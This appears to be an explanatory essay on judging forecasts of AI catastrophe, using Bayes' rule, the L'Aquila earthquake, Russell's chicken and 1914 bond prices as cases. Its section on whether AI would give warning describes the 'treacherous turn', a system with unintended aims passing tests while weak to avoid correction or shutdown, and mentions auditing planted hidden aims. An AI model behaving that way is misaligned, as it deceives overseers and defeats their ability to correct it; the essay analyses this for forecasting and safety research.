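# Forecasts of AI catastrophe before and after the event

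## What does it mean to forecast an AI catastrophe, and to judge the forecast afterwards?

A forecast of AI catastrophe is a probability, stated in advance, that artificial intelligence will cause the death of a large share of humanity, human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Researchers, company executives, expert panels, prediction markets and, recently, AI systems have made such forecasts. A person's own estimate is informally called their p(doom). The estimates vary widely, and nobody has yet been able to compare one with an actual catastrophe, because none has happened.

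Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability to an AI catastrophe by 2030, the catastrophe happens in 2029, and survivors ask whether her forecast was wrong. Their question conflates two assessments. The first is her ex ante forecast, a probability based on the evidence available before anyone knew the outcome. The second is the survivors' ex post judgement, which draws on the outcome, which she could not have known.

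Three explanations would fit her case. She may have made a sound forecast and been unlucky. She may have overlooked available evidence or given it too little weight, a mistake that a careful colleague could have pointed out at the time. Or the decisive evidence may have been unobtainable, perhaps because it lay in a property of the AI system that no existing test could detect. In that case, 1% was the right figure for anyone in her position, even though someone with full information would have said 90%.

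### What a figure of 1% claims

The probability of a single event such as an AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly the forecaster expects the event given what she knows. It can't be measured as a frequency, because the 2020s can't be repeated. A forecaster who sincerely gives a probability of 1% should regard a bet on the catastrophe at 99 to 1 as fair.

Degrees of belief can still rest on counting. Forecasters usually start with a base rate, the frequency of the event in a reference class, which is a set of past cases that resemble the present one. Car insurers, for example, use past drivers as the class. Counting is harder for AI catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a forecasting contest that defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and notes that perhaps nothing in recorded history qualifies.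 The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20%, but over decades. Without the five-year limit, the count rises from roughly zero to two. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction by AI has no usable reference class and no reliable theory from which to deduce a probability, which leaves only subjective estimates. It concedes that the uniqueness of an event is a matter of degree.

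Subjective estimates can be checked for calibration. A well-calibrated forecaster is one for whom, for example, about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance happen. Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts, so a single forecast of 1% can be neither well nor badly calibrated. Few forecasts about advanced AI have resolved so far. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses.

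### Bayes' rule and an earthquake

Forecasters also have to revise. Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a degree of belief, and it is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 1% becomes 1 to 99:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. According to the seismologist Thomas Jordan, in Discover, small earthquakes can raise the risk of a large one by as much as a thousandfold, yet only to about 1% per day. This implies a risk of about 1 in 100,000 on an ordinary day. The small earthquakes therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, which raises the odds from about 1 to 100,000 to about 1 to 100. A large earthquake remains very improbable despite this strong evidence because its initial probability was so low.

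To calculate a likelihood ratio for a warning sign, we need to know how often the sign precedes the event and how often it appears with no event following. People have proposed many warning signs of earthquakes, such as radon gas, but often nobody knows how frequently they appear without an earthquake following. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting concluded in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009) that nobody can evaluate a warning sign without that information.

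Italy had convened that commission after a deadly earthquake followed a forecast that a large one was unlikely. Tremors had been shaking the town of L'Aquila since January 2009, and on 30 March one reached magnitude 4.1. A government advisory body, the Major Risks Committee, met the next day. Officials said the probability of a substantially larger earthquake remained small. On 6 April an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people. A court convicted seven participants in the meeting of manslaughter. An appeal court later cleared six of them and cut the seventh's sentence from six years to two (Physics World, *L'Aquila verdict quashed*).

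People have defended each of the three explanations in this case. Jordan's estimate, which Inside Higher Ed also gives as on the order of 1%, supports bad luck. *Keystone Cops Italy prosecutes seismologists for failure to predict deadly quake*, a letter on the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's website, puts the chance of dying that night at less than 1 in 100,000, even for a resident of the weakest type of building. According to the letter, the hazard would have had to be a hundred to a thousand times greater to justify evacuation.

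The trial judge faulted the experts for misjudging the evidence, not for failing to predict the earthquake. He called their risk analysis "superficial, approximate and generic" (quoted in ZME Science, 2015). His criticism has some merit if the reports of the meeting are accurate, because according to Physics World the committee concluded that a swarm of tremors did not increase the risk. Under Bayes' rule, that conclusion implies a likelihood ratio of 1, whereas Jordan's figure is up to 1,000.

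As for unobtainable evidence, the commission found no convincing sign of a diagnostic precursor in the L'Aquila data, even when seismologists searched them afterwards. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), the commission's full report, notes that tremors can be labelled "foreshocks" only in retrospect. Until the earthquake on 6 April, the L'Aquila tremors were a swarm like many others in that part of Italy.

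These explanations conflict less than the two verdicts suggest, because they concern different things. A probability of about 1% per day is defensible, but the reasoning attributed to the committee is not. The word "small" hid this difference because it describes both 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. Jordan argued in Scientific American that scientists should state numerical odds and avoid phrases such as "low chance". According to the same article, an official who was not a seismologist told the press before the earthquake that there was "no danger". That statement denied the risk altogether, which none of the estimates above supports.

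### What one outcome can settle

Suppose a reviewer was 95% confident that the evidence of the time supported the forecaster's 1%, and gave the other 5% to the view that the same evidence, properly weighed, supported 20%. The odds in her favour are 19 to 1. If the catastrophe then happens, the odds become 19 to 20, close to even, because it was twenty times more probable on the second view. The outcome counts quite heavily against her. But a reviewer who began at 99.9% would still be about 98% sure, after the same event, that she had weighed the evidence correctly.

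When an event forecast at 1% happens, a reviewer cannot tell from the outcome whether the forecaster was unlucky or lacked evidence that was out of reach. In both cases the available evidence supported 1%, so the event had the same 1% chance as seen beforehand. The two explanations differ in whether better instruments or more access would have raised the figure, which matters a good deal for the next forecast. To find out, the reviewer must check the record for what evidence existed on the date of the forecast, who could see it, and how much weight the forecaster gave it.

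### Which event, and by when

A forecast can be judged only if the forecaster has said what she is forecasting. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied the accuracy of expert predictions, had a remedy for vague forecasts, which the columnist Tim Harford summarizes as tying the forecast to some objective measure, then setting a deadline and waiting. Harford adds that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. Even then, the forecast should still be tied to an objective measure.

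The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, asks in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* about an event that, within five years, kills more than a tenth of everyone living when the period began. That is some 800 million people. Extinction is a far narrower event, and a forecaster who gives it a higher probability than the death of a tenth of humanity, for the same cause and period, has contradicted herself. (The contest described by Astral Codex Ten counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction.)

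Permanent loss of control can occur without either of these. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), describes AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". That could happen with few deaths. Conversely, a group of people could use an obedient AI system to design a pathogen and kill a tenth of humanity without losing control of the system. The term "existential catastrophe" covers several of these outcomes. It includes extinction and, in the definition that *Extinction of the human species* cites, the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects equating the term with extinction.

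"Catastrophic" can also mean something much smaller. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a survey of experts, defines it as more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a comparable scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median probability of 62% to an AI-driven "major harm event" by 2050, defined as one with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damages. A reader who took that for a forecast of the 10% event would overestimate its probability by a factor of about thirty.

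A forecast also needs to define what counts as AI causing a catastrophe. Some of the Institute's panellists argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others treated the familiar dangers as separate from AI. After the same pandemic, the two groups might disagree about whether the forecast had come true. A forecast may also be conditional. In a 2023 survey that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, assuming that someone develops AI that outperforms humans at every task. Anyone who doubts that assumption has to discount the figure.

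The probability in a forecast depends on the deadline as much as on the event. Any forecast with a deadline implies a hazard rate, which is the probability that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. The simplest long-term earthquake models keep this rate constant, however long it has been since the last earthquake. With a constant hazard of 1% a year, the probability of at least one event is just under 10% over ten years and about 53% over seventy-five. L'Aquila lay in a zone that Italy's 2004 hazard map had marked as one of the most dangerous in the country. It was reasonable to forecast that a large earthquake on the fault there would be unsurprising over decades but very unlikely on any given day. For AI, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts by a group of AI models in which the probability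 of a single event rises from 0.01% within twelve months to 12.3% by 2100.

Forecasts also tend to lose their definitions and deadlines as people repeat them. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but a few lines later gives the deadline for the same 10% as 2030, about six years too early. The *International Agreement* paper reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a probability of 10–25% that something will go "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that he gave 25% to human extinction. The two reports may draw on different remarks, but they describe different outcomes, since civilisation can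 go badly wrong without everyone dying.

Defining terms would resolve some of the disagreement over AI risk, but not all of it. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together a worried group and a sceptical group, whose forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%, respectively. When asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups gave 40% and 30%, respectively, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Much of their dispute was evidently about timing and severity. But they remained more than a hundredfold apart on the question with the fixed definition, and Sarma and colleagues likewise found that people with similar training, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*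 (2026) recommends that an extinction probability come with its time horizon, endpoint, evidence and assumptions about how people will deploy AI. A reviewer would need all four to judge the forecast after the event.

### Whose forecast it is

A panel's forecast is harder to review afterwards than one person's, because one person can explain what she was thinking. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) uses for comparison a survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. If the catastrophe happened, the median would look like a failure, even though some respondents had considered the catastrophe more likely than not. A median has no reasoning of its own, so a reviewer would have to examine the reasons behind individual answers, if anybody had collected them. Prediction markets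 and forecasting platforms, such as Manifold and Metaculus, whose figures *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compares, are also hard to review, because a price or a crowd average can move without anyone writing down why.

AI systems now make forecasts too, and give reasons when asked. But many models probably don't amount to many separate forecasters. Kauk asked 241 models the same question and thinks their answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, because 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

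Companies that build AI systems hold internal test results that outsiders never see. Evidence that an academic could not have obtained in 2028 may have been on a company's servers. In that case, a 1% forecast for the same event and deadline would be sound if it came from the academic but negligent if it came from the company.

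## Why can a sound forecast stay low until the event happens?

A forecaster may have all the evidence anyone could get, weigh it correctly, and still give a catastrophe a low probability the day before it happens. This is possible if the danger is constant from year to year, so that no year stands out, or if everything forecasters can observe looks the same whether or not a catastrophe is coming.

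### A danger that is the same every year

Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening in any given year, regardless of what happened in earlier years, and forecasters know this. The chance of avoiding it is 99.5% for one year and 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%, for fifty years, so the fifty-year risk is about 22%. Yet the correct forecast for each year is 0.5%, including the year the catastrophe happens.

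Whatever year the catastrophe happens, survivors who look up the last annual forecast will find that it was 0.5%. They can't hold that figure against the forecaster, because she had no better estimate to give.

A forecast with a fixed deadline falls as the deadline approaches, even if the yearly risk stays the same. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 0.5% a year. In 2026, the risk of one by 2076 is 22%. If twenty-five years pass without one, the risk by 2076 falls to about 12%, and by the start of the last year it is 0.5%. The world has not become any safer, and a forecast made in any of those years for the following fifty would still be 22%. If the catastrophe happens in the last year, it happens when the forecast for 2076 is at its lowest.

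In practice nobody knows the hazard rate, so quiet years are some evidence about it. A forecaster who thinks annual hazards of 0.1% and 2% are equally likely starts with a forecast of 1.05% for the coming year. After twenty-five quiet years, she should assign the higher hazard a probability of only about 38%, and her annual forecast drops to about 0.8%. For AI, the hazard presumably also changes as systems become more capable, so quiet years with weak systems are poor evidence about years with strong ones.

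### Evidence that fits a dangerous world and a safe one

Suppose the world is either dangerous, meaning that AI systems will cause a catastrophe once they pass some critical level of capability, or safe, meaning that they never will. The forecaster gives the dangerous world a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Both worlds are calm until systems reach the critical level, so each calm year has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves her odds unchanged. If the world is dangerous, the catastrophe arrives while her forecast is still 5%.

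The example depends on the danger being absent until systems reach the critical level. If the dangerous world could also show trouble earlier, each quiet year would make that world less probable. Suppose it has a 10% chance of showing trouble each year and the safe world has none. A quiet year is then 0.9 times as probable in the dangerous world as in the safe one. One such year lowers the odds of the dangerous world from 1:19 to 0.9:19, a probability of about 4.5%. The forecast falls to 1.8% after ten quiet years and 0.6% after twenty.

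If the world is dangerous, this forecaster's correct reasoning has moved her steadily away from the truth. She has also been unlucky, since a dangerous world has only a 12% chance of getting through twenty years without trouble. In most such worlds, she would have seen trouble and immediately raised her forecast to 100%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, her future forecast is still 5%, as the martingale property requires (a rational forecaster's expected future probability equals her present one).

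| Quiet years so far | Risk in what remains of 50 years, at 0.5% a year | Dangerous world that gives no sign | Dangerous world with a 10% chance of trouble each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 22% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% | 1.8% |
| 25 | 12% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 49 | 0.5% | 5% | 0.03% |

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example that he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. Someone plans a long drive for the afternoon, with a 10% chance that the trip will be cancelled. Suppose that one in a thousand such drives ends in an accident. In the morning, the probability of an accident that day is 0.09%. It rises to 0.1% when the driver sets off, then falls with every mile, to about 0.05% halfway. If there is an accident, the driver's estimate jumps from under 0.1% to nearly 100% in about a second. Drivers very rarely spend an hour thinking that they will probably crash,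 and most of those who do crash were right to consider it unlikely beforehand.

### Russell's chicken

A forecast that stays low until the event can also be a mistake. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose keeper feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Nassim Taleb retold the story in *The Black Swan* (2007) with a turkey that is fed for a thousand days and trusts people most just before they kill it.

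The bird makes two forecasts, and only one of them is bad. "There will be food tomorrow" is right on 1,000 days out of 1,001. The bad forecast is "my keeper means me well", which the bird believes more confidently after every meal. A keeper who plans to eat the bird feeds it as reliably as one who keeps it as a pet, so the likelihood ratio of a meal is 1. If the bird began at even odds between being a pet and being food, it should still have been at even odds on the last morning.

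Whether a long quiet period justifies a low forecast therefore depends on how likely that quiet would be if the danger were real. The driver's case differs from that of the bird in the henhouse because statistics on millions of other journeys show, before the driver sets off, that the risk is low. The bird had no such statistics, unless it could have noticed that other birds vanished every December. In that case it was worse than unlucky, because it overlooked available evidence.

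### Are these probabilities arbitrary?

If quiet years leave a forecast where it began, the forecast depends heavily on its starting figure, and forecasters disagree about that figure. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, makes a general argument about this disagreement. It calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks reach about the same figure from the same evidence. The probability of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical, even though nobody has seen such an impact, because routine observations of orbits provide direct evidence about it and would move any sensible starting estimate towards the same narrow range.

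The essay argues that, in the case of AI, the history so far fits both a theory on which everyone dies and a theory on which all goes well. The likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, so each forecaster ends up with roughly the probability she started with. The essay calls this "partial identification", a term from econometrics for when the data narrow a quantity to a range but not to a single value.

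According to the essay, averaging over many theories, most of them moderate, does not guarantee a stable forecast, because the weight each theory gets depends on the forecaster's basic concepts. The essay draws on algorithmic information theory, in which a theory's prior probability depends on the length of the shortest program that expresses it, and each extra bit halves the probability. That length depends on the programming language. A forecaster whose basic concepts concern misaligned optimisation can describe a disaster with a short program but needs a long one for a world in which institutions adapt and cope. The reverse may be true for a forecaster with different basic concepts.

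Suppose the alarming theories together imply an 80% risk and the reassuring ones 1%. A forecaster whose language favours the alarming group by ten bits, a factor of about a thousand, will have an average close to 80%, while one whose language favours the reassuring group by the same amount will have an average close to 1%. Moderate theories don't narrow this gap if they are grouped with either the alarming or the reassuring ones. The disagreement cannot exceed the number of bits needed to translate one language into the other, but according to the essay, this number is large when people start from really different concepts.

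New evidence may not bring the two camps' forecasts closer together. The essay gives the hypothetical example of an AI model that finds many previously unknown security flaws in software. One camp concludes that AI capabilities are advancing faster than our ability to control them, and raises its probability of catastrophe. The other concludes that the discovery will prompt regulators to act, and lowers its probability. If enough observations work like this, the gap between the forecasts grows and shrinks without closing.

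A reader objected in the comments that aliens whose planet no meteor had ever hit would not call their chance of extinction unknowable if they saw one the size of the Moon heading for them, because they know physics. The reader argued that people on both sides of the AI dispute likewise reason from models of how algorithms, economies and governments work, and that the everyday world is full of evidence about those. In the reader's view, an ideal reasoner with enough patience could use this evidence to reach a conclusion that no longer depended on its starting opinion.

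The essay's author replied that the aliens face a new event produced by a familiar mechanism. They agree on the laws of motion and need only measure the meteor, whereas people disagree about the mechanism behind AI catastrophe. The author conceded that some frameworks may predict aspects of the world better than their rivals do. But people on either side can combine their view of catastrophe with whatever account of algorithms and economics works best. Once both sides have done this, their theories predict the same present, so everyday evidence can't show which is right.

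I don't think either side can treat this as settled yet, because the reply assumes what it needs to show. A part added to a theory can have consequences of its own. If the added part includes the claim that training tends to give AI systems aims that they conceal, experiments on today's systems can provide evidence about it. The likelihood ratio is 1 only where nobody can name an observation that the two theories predict differently, and that has to be checked for each theory.

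The essay also overstates its case when it claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the starting opinions unchanged. If a theory puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.5% a year, the probability of a thousand years without one is about 0.7%. Those years would therefore lower the theory's odds by a factor of about 150 relative to a theory that predicts no catastrophe. The only theories of danger that would lose no support are those that place it beyond a threshold no system had yet crossed.

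If catastrophe is defined as the "permanent loss of humanity's potential", no finite stretch of history can confirm it, because humanity might still recover later. Any rule that classifies futures after a finite time will misclassify some of them. This is a problem for forecasts of permanent loss of control, but hardly for a forecast that a tenth of humanity will die within five years, which survivors could verify by counting the deaths.

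*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* proposes that rival camps agree in advance on events that would have to precede a catastrophe, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources on its own. The camps must also agree on which way such an event should move their forecasts, or one will raise its forecast and the other will lower it. This only works if a catastrophe would have visible precursors, and people who worry about AI disagree about whether it would.

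### Would AI give warning?

A dangerous AI system might give little warning because it behaves well while it is weak. Nick Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose a system has aims its makers did not intend, and can work out that they would correct it or switch it off if they noticed. While it is too weak to stop them, cooperating serves its aims best, so it passes their tests and they give it more access. It stops cooperating once resistance would succeed. Until then its record matches that of a trustworthy system, so another passed test has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely changes the probability that the system is dangerous.

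Abrupt gains in capability could have the same effect without any deceit. If a new version of a system can do far more than the last one, accurate tests of the last one may not apply to it, and people would then first learn of a dangerous capability when the system used it.

Some people expect plenty of warning, partly because concealment is a skill. If AI systems acquire skills gradually, the first ones with hidden aims should be bad at hiding them, or should act too early and fail. Many companies run many copies of many models in varied conditions, so somebody should catch a few. Harm should also grow by degrees, with fraud, damaged computer systems and some deaths long before anything that could kill hundreds of millions. People who expect this can point to the 2026 incidents involving AI agents.

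Small failures, like foreshocks, should raise a forecast only if they are more common in a dangerous world than in a safe one, and safe technologies fail too. If a serious incident has a 30% chance of happening each year in the dangerous world and 10% in the safe world, one incident raises a forecast of 5% to about 14%. If the chance is 30% in both worlds, the forecast should stay at 5%, however frightening the incident was.

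The two views differ on what the years before a catastrophe would look like. If AI gives no warning, systems will pass their tests, failures will be minor and unrelated, and careful forecasts will be flat or falling when the catastrophe comes. If AI gives warning, developers will catch systems in clumsy deceptions, the damage will grow, and careful forecasts will rise well beforehand. Both views are compatible with a high or low probability of catastrophe. Someone can think that AI is very dangerous and will give ample warning, or that it is probably safe but that any catastrophe would come without warning.

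### Can the no-warning view be refuted?

Critics often object that nothing could count against the no-warning view. Quiet years can't, since the view predicts them, but they can't support it either. Someone who grows more afraid with each quiet year, because a deceptive system would avoid raising alarm, is treating the quiet as evidence of danger, much as the chicken treated each feeding as evidence that it was safe.

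The charge succeeds against people who count every alarming result as confirmation and dismiss every reassuring one as what a deceptive system would produce. Under Bayes' rule, if failing a test raises the forecast, passing it must lower the forecast. Suppose a dangerous system fails a test 20% of the time and a safe one fails it 1% of the time. A failure raises a forecast of 5% to about 51%, and a pass lowers it to about 4.1%. The reduction is small because most dangerous systems would also pass.

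The view also rests on premises that researchers can test before any catastrophe. They can measure whether capabilities arrive in jumps, and whether systems behave differently when they have reason to think that nobody is watching. They can train a model to have a hidden aim and see whether auditors who don't know the aim can find it. If auditors reliably found planted aims, and found none in ordinary models, that would be evidence for the safe world. A defender who replies that a more capable system would fool the auditors may be right, but is adding an assumption, and the view becomes less probable with each assumption added to explain an unfavourable result.

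A deadline also makes the no-warning view testable. Someone who claims that systems will reach the critical level by 2035, and that catastrophe will follow within a year, will have been wrong if no catastrophe has happened by the start of 2037. A no-warning view can't be refuted if it has neither a deadline nor a testable account of how systems come to hide their aims. The opposing view, that precursors would come first, is hard to correct because the clearest evidence against it would be a catastrophe without precursors, and there may be no survivors to revise the view.

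### London bond prices in 1914

London investors' forecast of the First World War stayed low almost until the war broke out. London was then the world's largest capital market, and its investors had money at stake and good sources. In *Earning from History?*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2008) examined weekly bond yields for June and July 1914. A bond's yield is its interest as a percentage of its price, so yields rise when investors sell and prices fall.

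British consols, government bonds with no repayment date, yielded 3.33% on 26 June, two days before a Bosnian Serb assassinated the Austrian archduke Franz Ferdinand. Three weeks later they yielded 3.29%, meaning their price had risen slightly. On 24 July the yield was back at 3.33%. It jumped only in the following week, to 3.55%, a fall in price of about 6%. Russian bonds yielded 4.13% every week until 24 July. Austrian yields rose earlier, from 4.65% on 10 July to 4.94% on 17 July, but investors apparently saw the quarrel as local. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July and did not reopen until January. Britain entered the war on 4 August.

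*Political Risk and the International Bond Market between the 1848 Revolution* (Ferguson, 2005) gives evidence against the idea that investors expected a war but thought it would not hurt bonds. In 1885, The Economist described how a European war would drain gold from London and depress government bonds. In 1899, the Warsaw financier Ivan Bloch estimated that war would lower the price of securities by 25 to 50%, and few commentators disagreed that prices would fall steeply.

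If investors expected war to cut the price of consols by 25%, Bloch's figure, then a rise of ten percentage points in the probability of war should have lowered the price by roughly 2.5% and lifted the yield from 3.33% to about 3.42%. No move of that size occurred before the last week of July. The 6% fall that week would correspond to a rise of about 25 points in the probability of war, but many investors were by then selling because they needed cash, so the price had become a less reliable measure of their expectations.

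Ferguson (2006), in *Political risk and the international bond market between the 1848 revolution*, found that political events moved the London bond market much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. He considered whether the spread of the gold standard, closer financial integration or changes in government finances explained this, but preferred a fourth explanation, the growing separation of national bond markets. He concluded that even this could not explain why London investors were so slow to see the danger in 1914.

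Investors may have been right to think war unlikely. Crises over Morocco and the Balkans had passed without a war between the great powers, and the July crisis looked like another. Ferguson argues that the war was not highly probable beforehand, "otherwise more contemporaries would have seen it coming". But the investors' failure to see it coming shows only that they thought it improbable, not that the evidence they had, or could have obtained, justified their opinion.

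Investors may instead have been like Taleb's turkey, growing more confident with each crisis that ended peacefully, even though those crises could also have ended peacefully in a Europe drifting towards war. Ferguson leans towards this reading when he suggests that plentiful money had lulled investors, and that they learn mainly from the past twenty-five years or so. He also tries a third position, taken from the economist John Maynard Keynes, that the prospect of a European war was uncertain and nobody had any basis for giving it a probability. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the war was improbable.

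At least some of the low yields have less dramatic explanations. *Financial Globalization and Emerging Market Bond Prices* finds that improvements in borrowing countries' economies account for an important part of the fall in their borrowing costs before 1914, though another important part remains unexplained. Before attributing the rest to overconfidence, it considers whether lenders were responding rationally to better protection of creditors. These explanations could help explain why yields were low in the years before the war, but not why consols barely moved in the three weeks after the assassination.

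Markets may also stay calm for reasons other than a low probability of disaster. Prices moved little during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, although nuclear war was widely recognised as possible. Ferguson suggests that investors saw no point in preparing their portfolios for a war that would leave them nothing to collect. The same problem would affect any attempt to estimate the probability of human extinction from share prices. In the published discussion of his paper, the economist Hélène Rey objected that he had only four cases, each with a different story, and that a calm market might simply be correct.

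In his account of the 1930s, by contrast, many of the same institutions did see a war coming. German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds were sliding by 1935. By October 1938 The Economist thought that nearly everyone in the City had considered a strong possibility of war. Investors remembered 1914, so they started from a higher probability. They also had better evidence. Hitler had brought back conscription, sent troops into the Rhineland and annexed Austria, and a government preparing for war was much more likely to do these things than one that wanted peace.

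## How far should a forecast move as evidence arrives?

London investors barely changed their minds about the risk of war in July 1914, while those of the 1930s changed theirs over several years. To judge whether either group moved by the right amount, we would need to know how strong the evidence in each piece of news was. Probability theory also sets some limits on how a forecast should move, whatever the news, and an outsider can check a forecaster against them without knowing the correct forecast.

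### Why today's forecast is an average of tomorrow's

In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith imagines someone who gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, which did not yet exist, will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the probability of doom at 50%. If it isn't, she will put it at 10%. (By doom he means an existential catastrophe from AI systems whose aims conflict with ours.) According to the law of total probability, the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is:

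*0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%*

Her forecast today should therefore be 42%. When the model comes out, her forecast has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32. Since 0.8 × 8 and 0.2 × 32 are both 6.4, the expected change is zero. The same calculation works for evidence with any number of possible results, because today's forecast already includes each result, weighted by its probability. This is why the martingale property holds. A forecaster who expects her probability to be higher next year, on average, has a reason to raise it now.

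People can break this rule without noticing. Carlsmith describes someone who imagines the same model from a distance and guesses that seeing it would put her forecast at only 20%, which makes her overall forecast 18%. But when she meets the model, she will be frightened and jump to 50%. Suppose she agrees today to sell a $30 ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, and the sale goes through only if the model is scary smart. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 to her by then. If the model is scary smart, she will value the ticket at $50 and have to sell it for $30. Nobody could collect on such a ticket after a real catastrophe, but the bet shows that her forecast today is inconsistent with the one she will make later.

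### Updates in a predictable direction

A rational forecaster can often predict which way her forecast will move, although the martingale property is often taken to mean that she can't. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election will almost certainly become more confident when she opens the newspaper. She has a 99% chance of gaining one percentage point and a 1% chance of losing ninety-nine, so her expected change is zero.

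Carlsmith gives another example, which he credits to Katja Grace. A man in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. If there is one, he thinks there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill him, so his probability of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile downstream will say so. If he sees no sign there, his probability of dying will rise to 10%, and if he sees the sign, it will drop to zero. He can predict that it will probably rise, but he has no reason to raise it now, because an 80% chance of gaining two percentage points balances a 20% chance of losing eight.

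Someone who thinks a danger is unlikely should usually expect to become less worried, because evidence tends to favour whatever is true and she thinks she is probably safe. The man in the boat is an exception because he finds out whether there is a waterfall before he finds out how big it is. Some moderate views about AI have this structure. A person may think that very advanced AI is likely by 2070, that it brings a small risk of catastrophe, and that she won't be able to rule out the risk until late. She should expect her forecast to rise gradually as the technology arrives, and to fall again if all goes well.

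That rise is limited too. When a forecaster observes something she thought 80% likely, her forecast can grow by a factor of at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. If the man in the boat sees no sign and raises his forecast from 8% to 50%, the missing sign cannot explain the change. Either he has learned something else, or one of his two figures was wrong.

Carlsmith also recalls hearing a worried researcher say in 2018 that he would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort". That breaks the rule, because if empirical evidence can raise a forecast, it must also be able to lower it.

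### The chance of ever becoming much more worried

Suppose a forecaster at 1% thought she had a 20% chance of reaching 10% at some point. If her forecasts are sound, the catastrophe happens in a tenth of the cases in which she reaches 10%. Those cases alone would contribute 20% × 10%, or 2%, to the probability of catastrophe, which is more than the 1% she started with. The most she can consistently allow is a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. In general:

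*chance of ever reaching probability c ≤ present probability ÷ c*

The limit becomes severe for very low forecasts. Carlsmith applies it to a figure from the philosopher David Thorstad, who put the probability of doom at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Anyone who holds that figure should give at most a 0.01% chance to ever reaching 0.2%, and at most one in 50,000 to ever reaching 1%. Now suppose that GPT-6 turns out to be impressive and the sceptic starts to feel that the risk might be 1% after all. If he had thought it more likely than not that GPT-6 would be that good, then its being that good can at most double his forecast, to 0.00004%. (Thorstad has since called his figure too generous. He also doubts that estimating this risk makes good methodological sense, which Carlsmith suspects is the larger disagreement.)

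The limit also applies to people who are waiting for others to be convinced. Someone may put the risk below 0.1% until a leading scientific journal publishes the case for it. If he thinks there is a 10% chance of such an article within ten years, and that it would raise his forecast above 1%, his forecast should already be above 0.1%.

The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone who puts the probability of doom at 99.99% puts survival at 0.01%, so the chance that their estimate of survival ever rises to 1% is at most 1%. They must therefore be at least 99% sure that no discovery, treaty or run of good results will ever lower their estimate of doom to 99%.

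All this assumes that the forecaster has already thought through everything she knows, which nobody has. Carlsmith gives the example of someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. According to the formula, she had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of ever making that change, though she only thought for another second. Most people who say "one in a million" about AI are probably not nearly that sure they won't change their minds, but they can still use the formula to see that they meant a larger number.

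### How much movement is too much?

A forecaster can also move too often. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement by summing the squared changes in a probability. They prove that a rational forecaster who starts at probability *p* and eventually learns the answer has an expected total of *p*(1 − *p*), however the evidence arrives.

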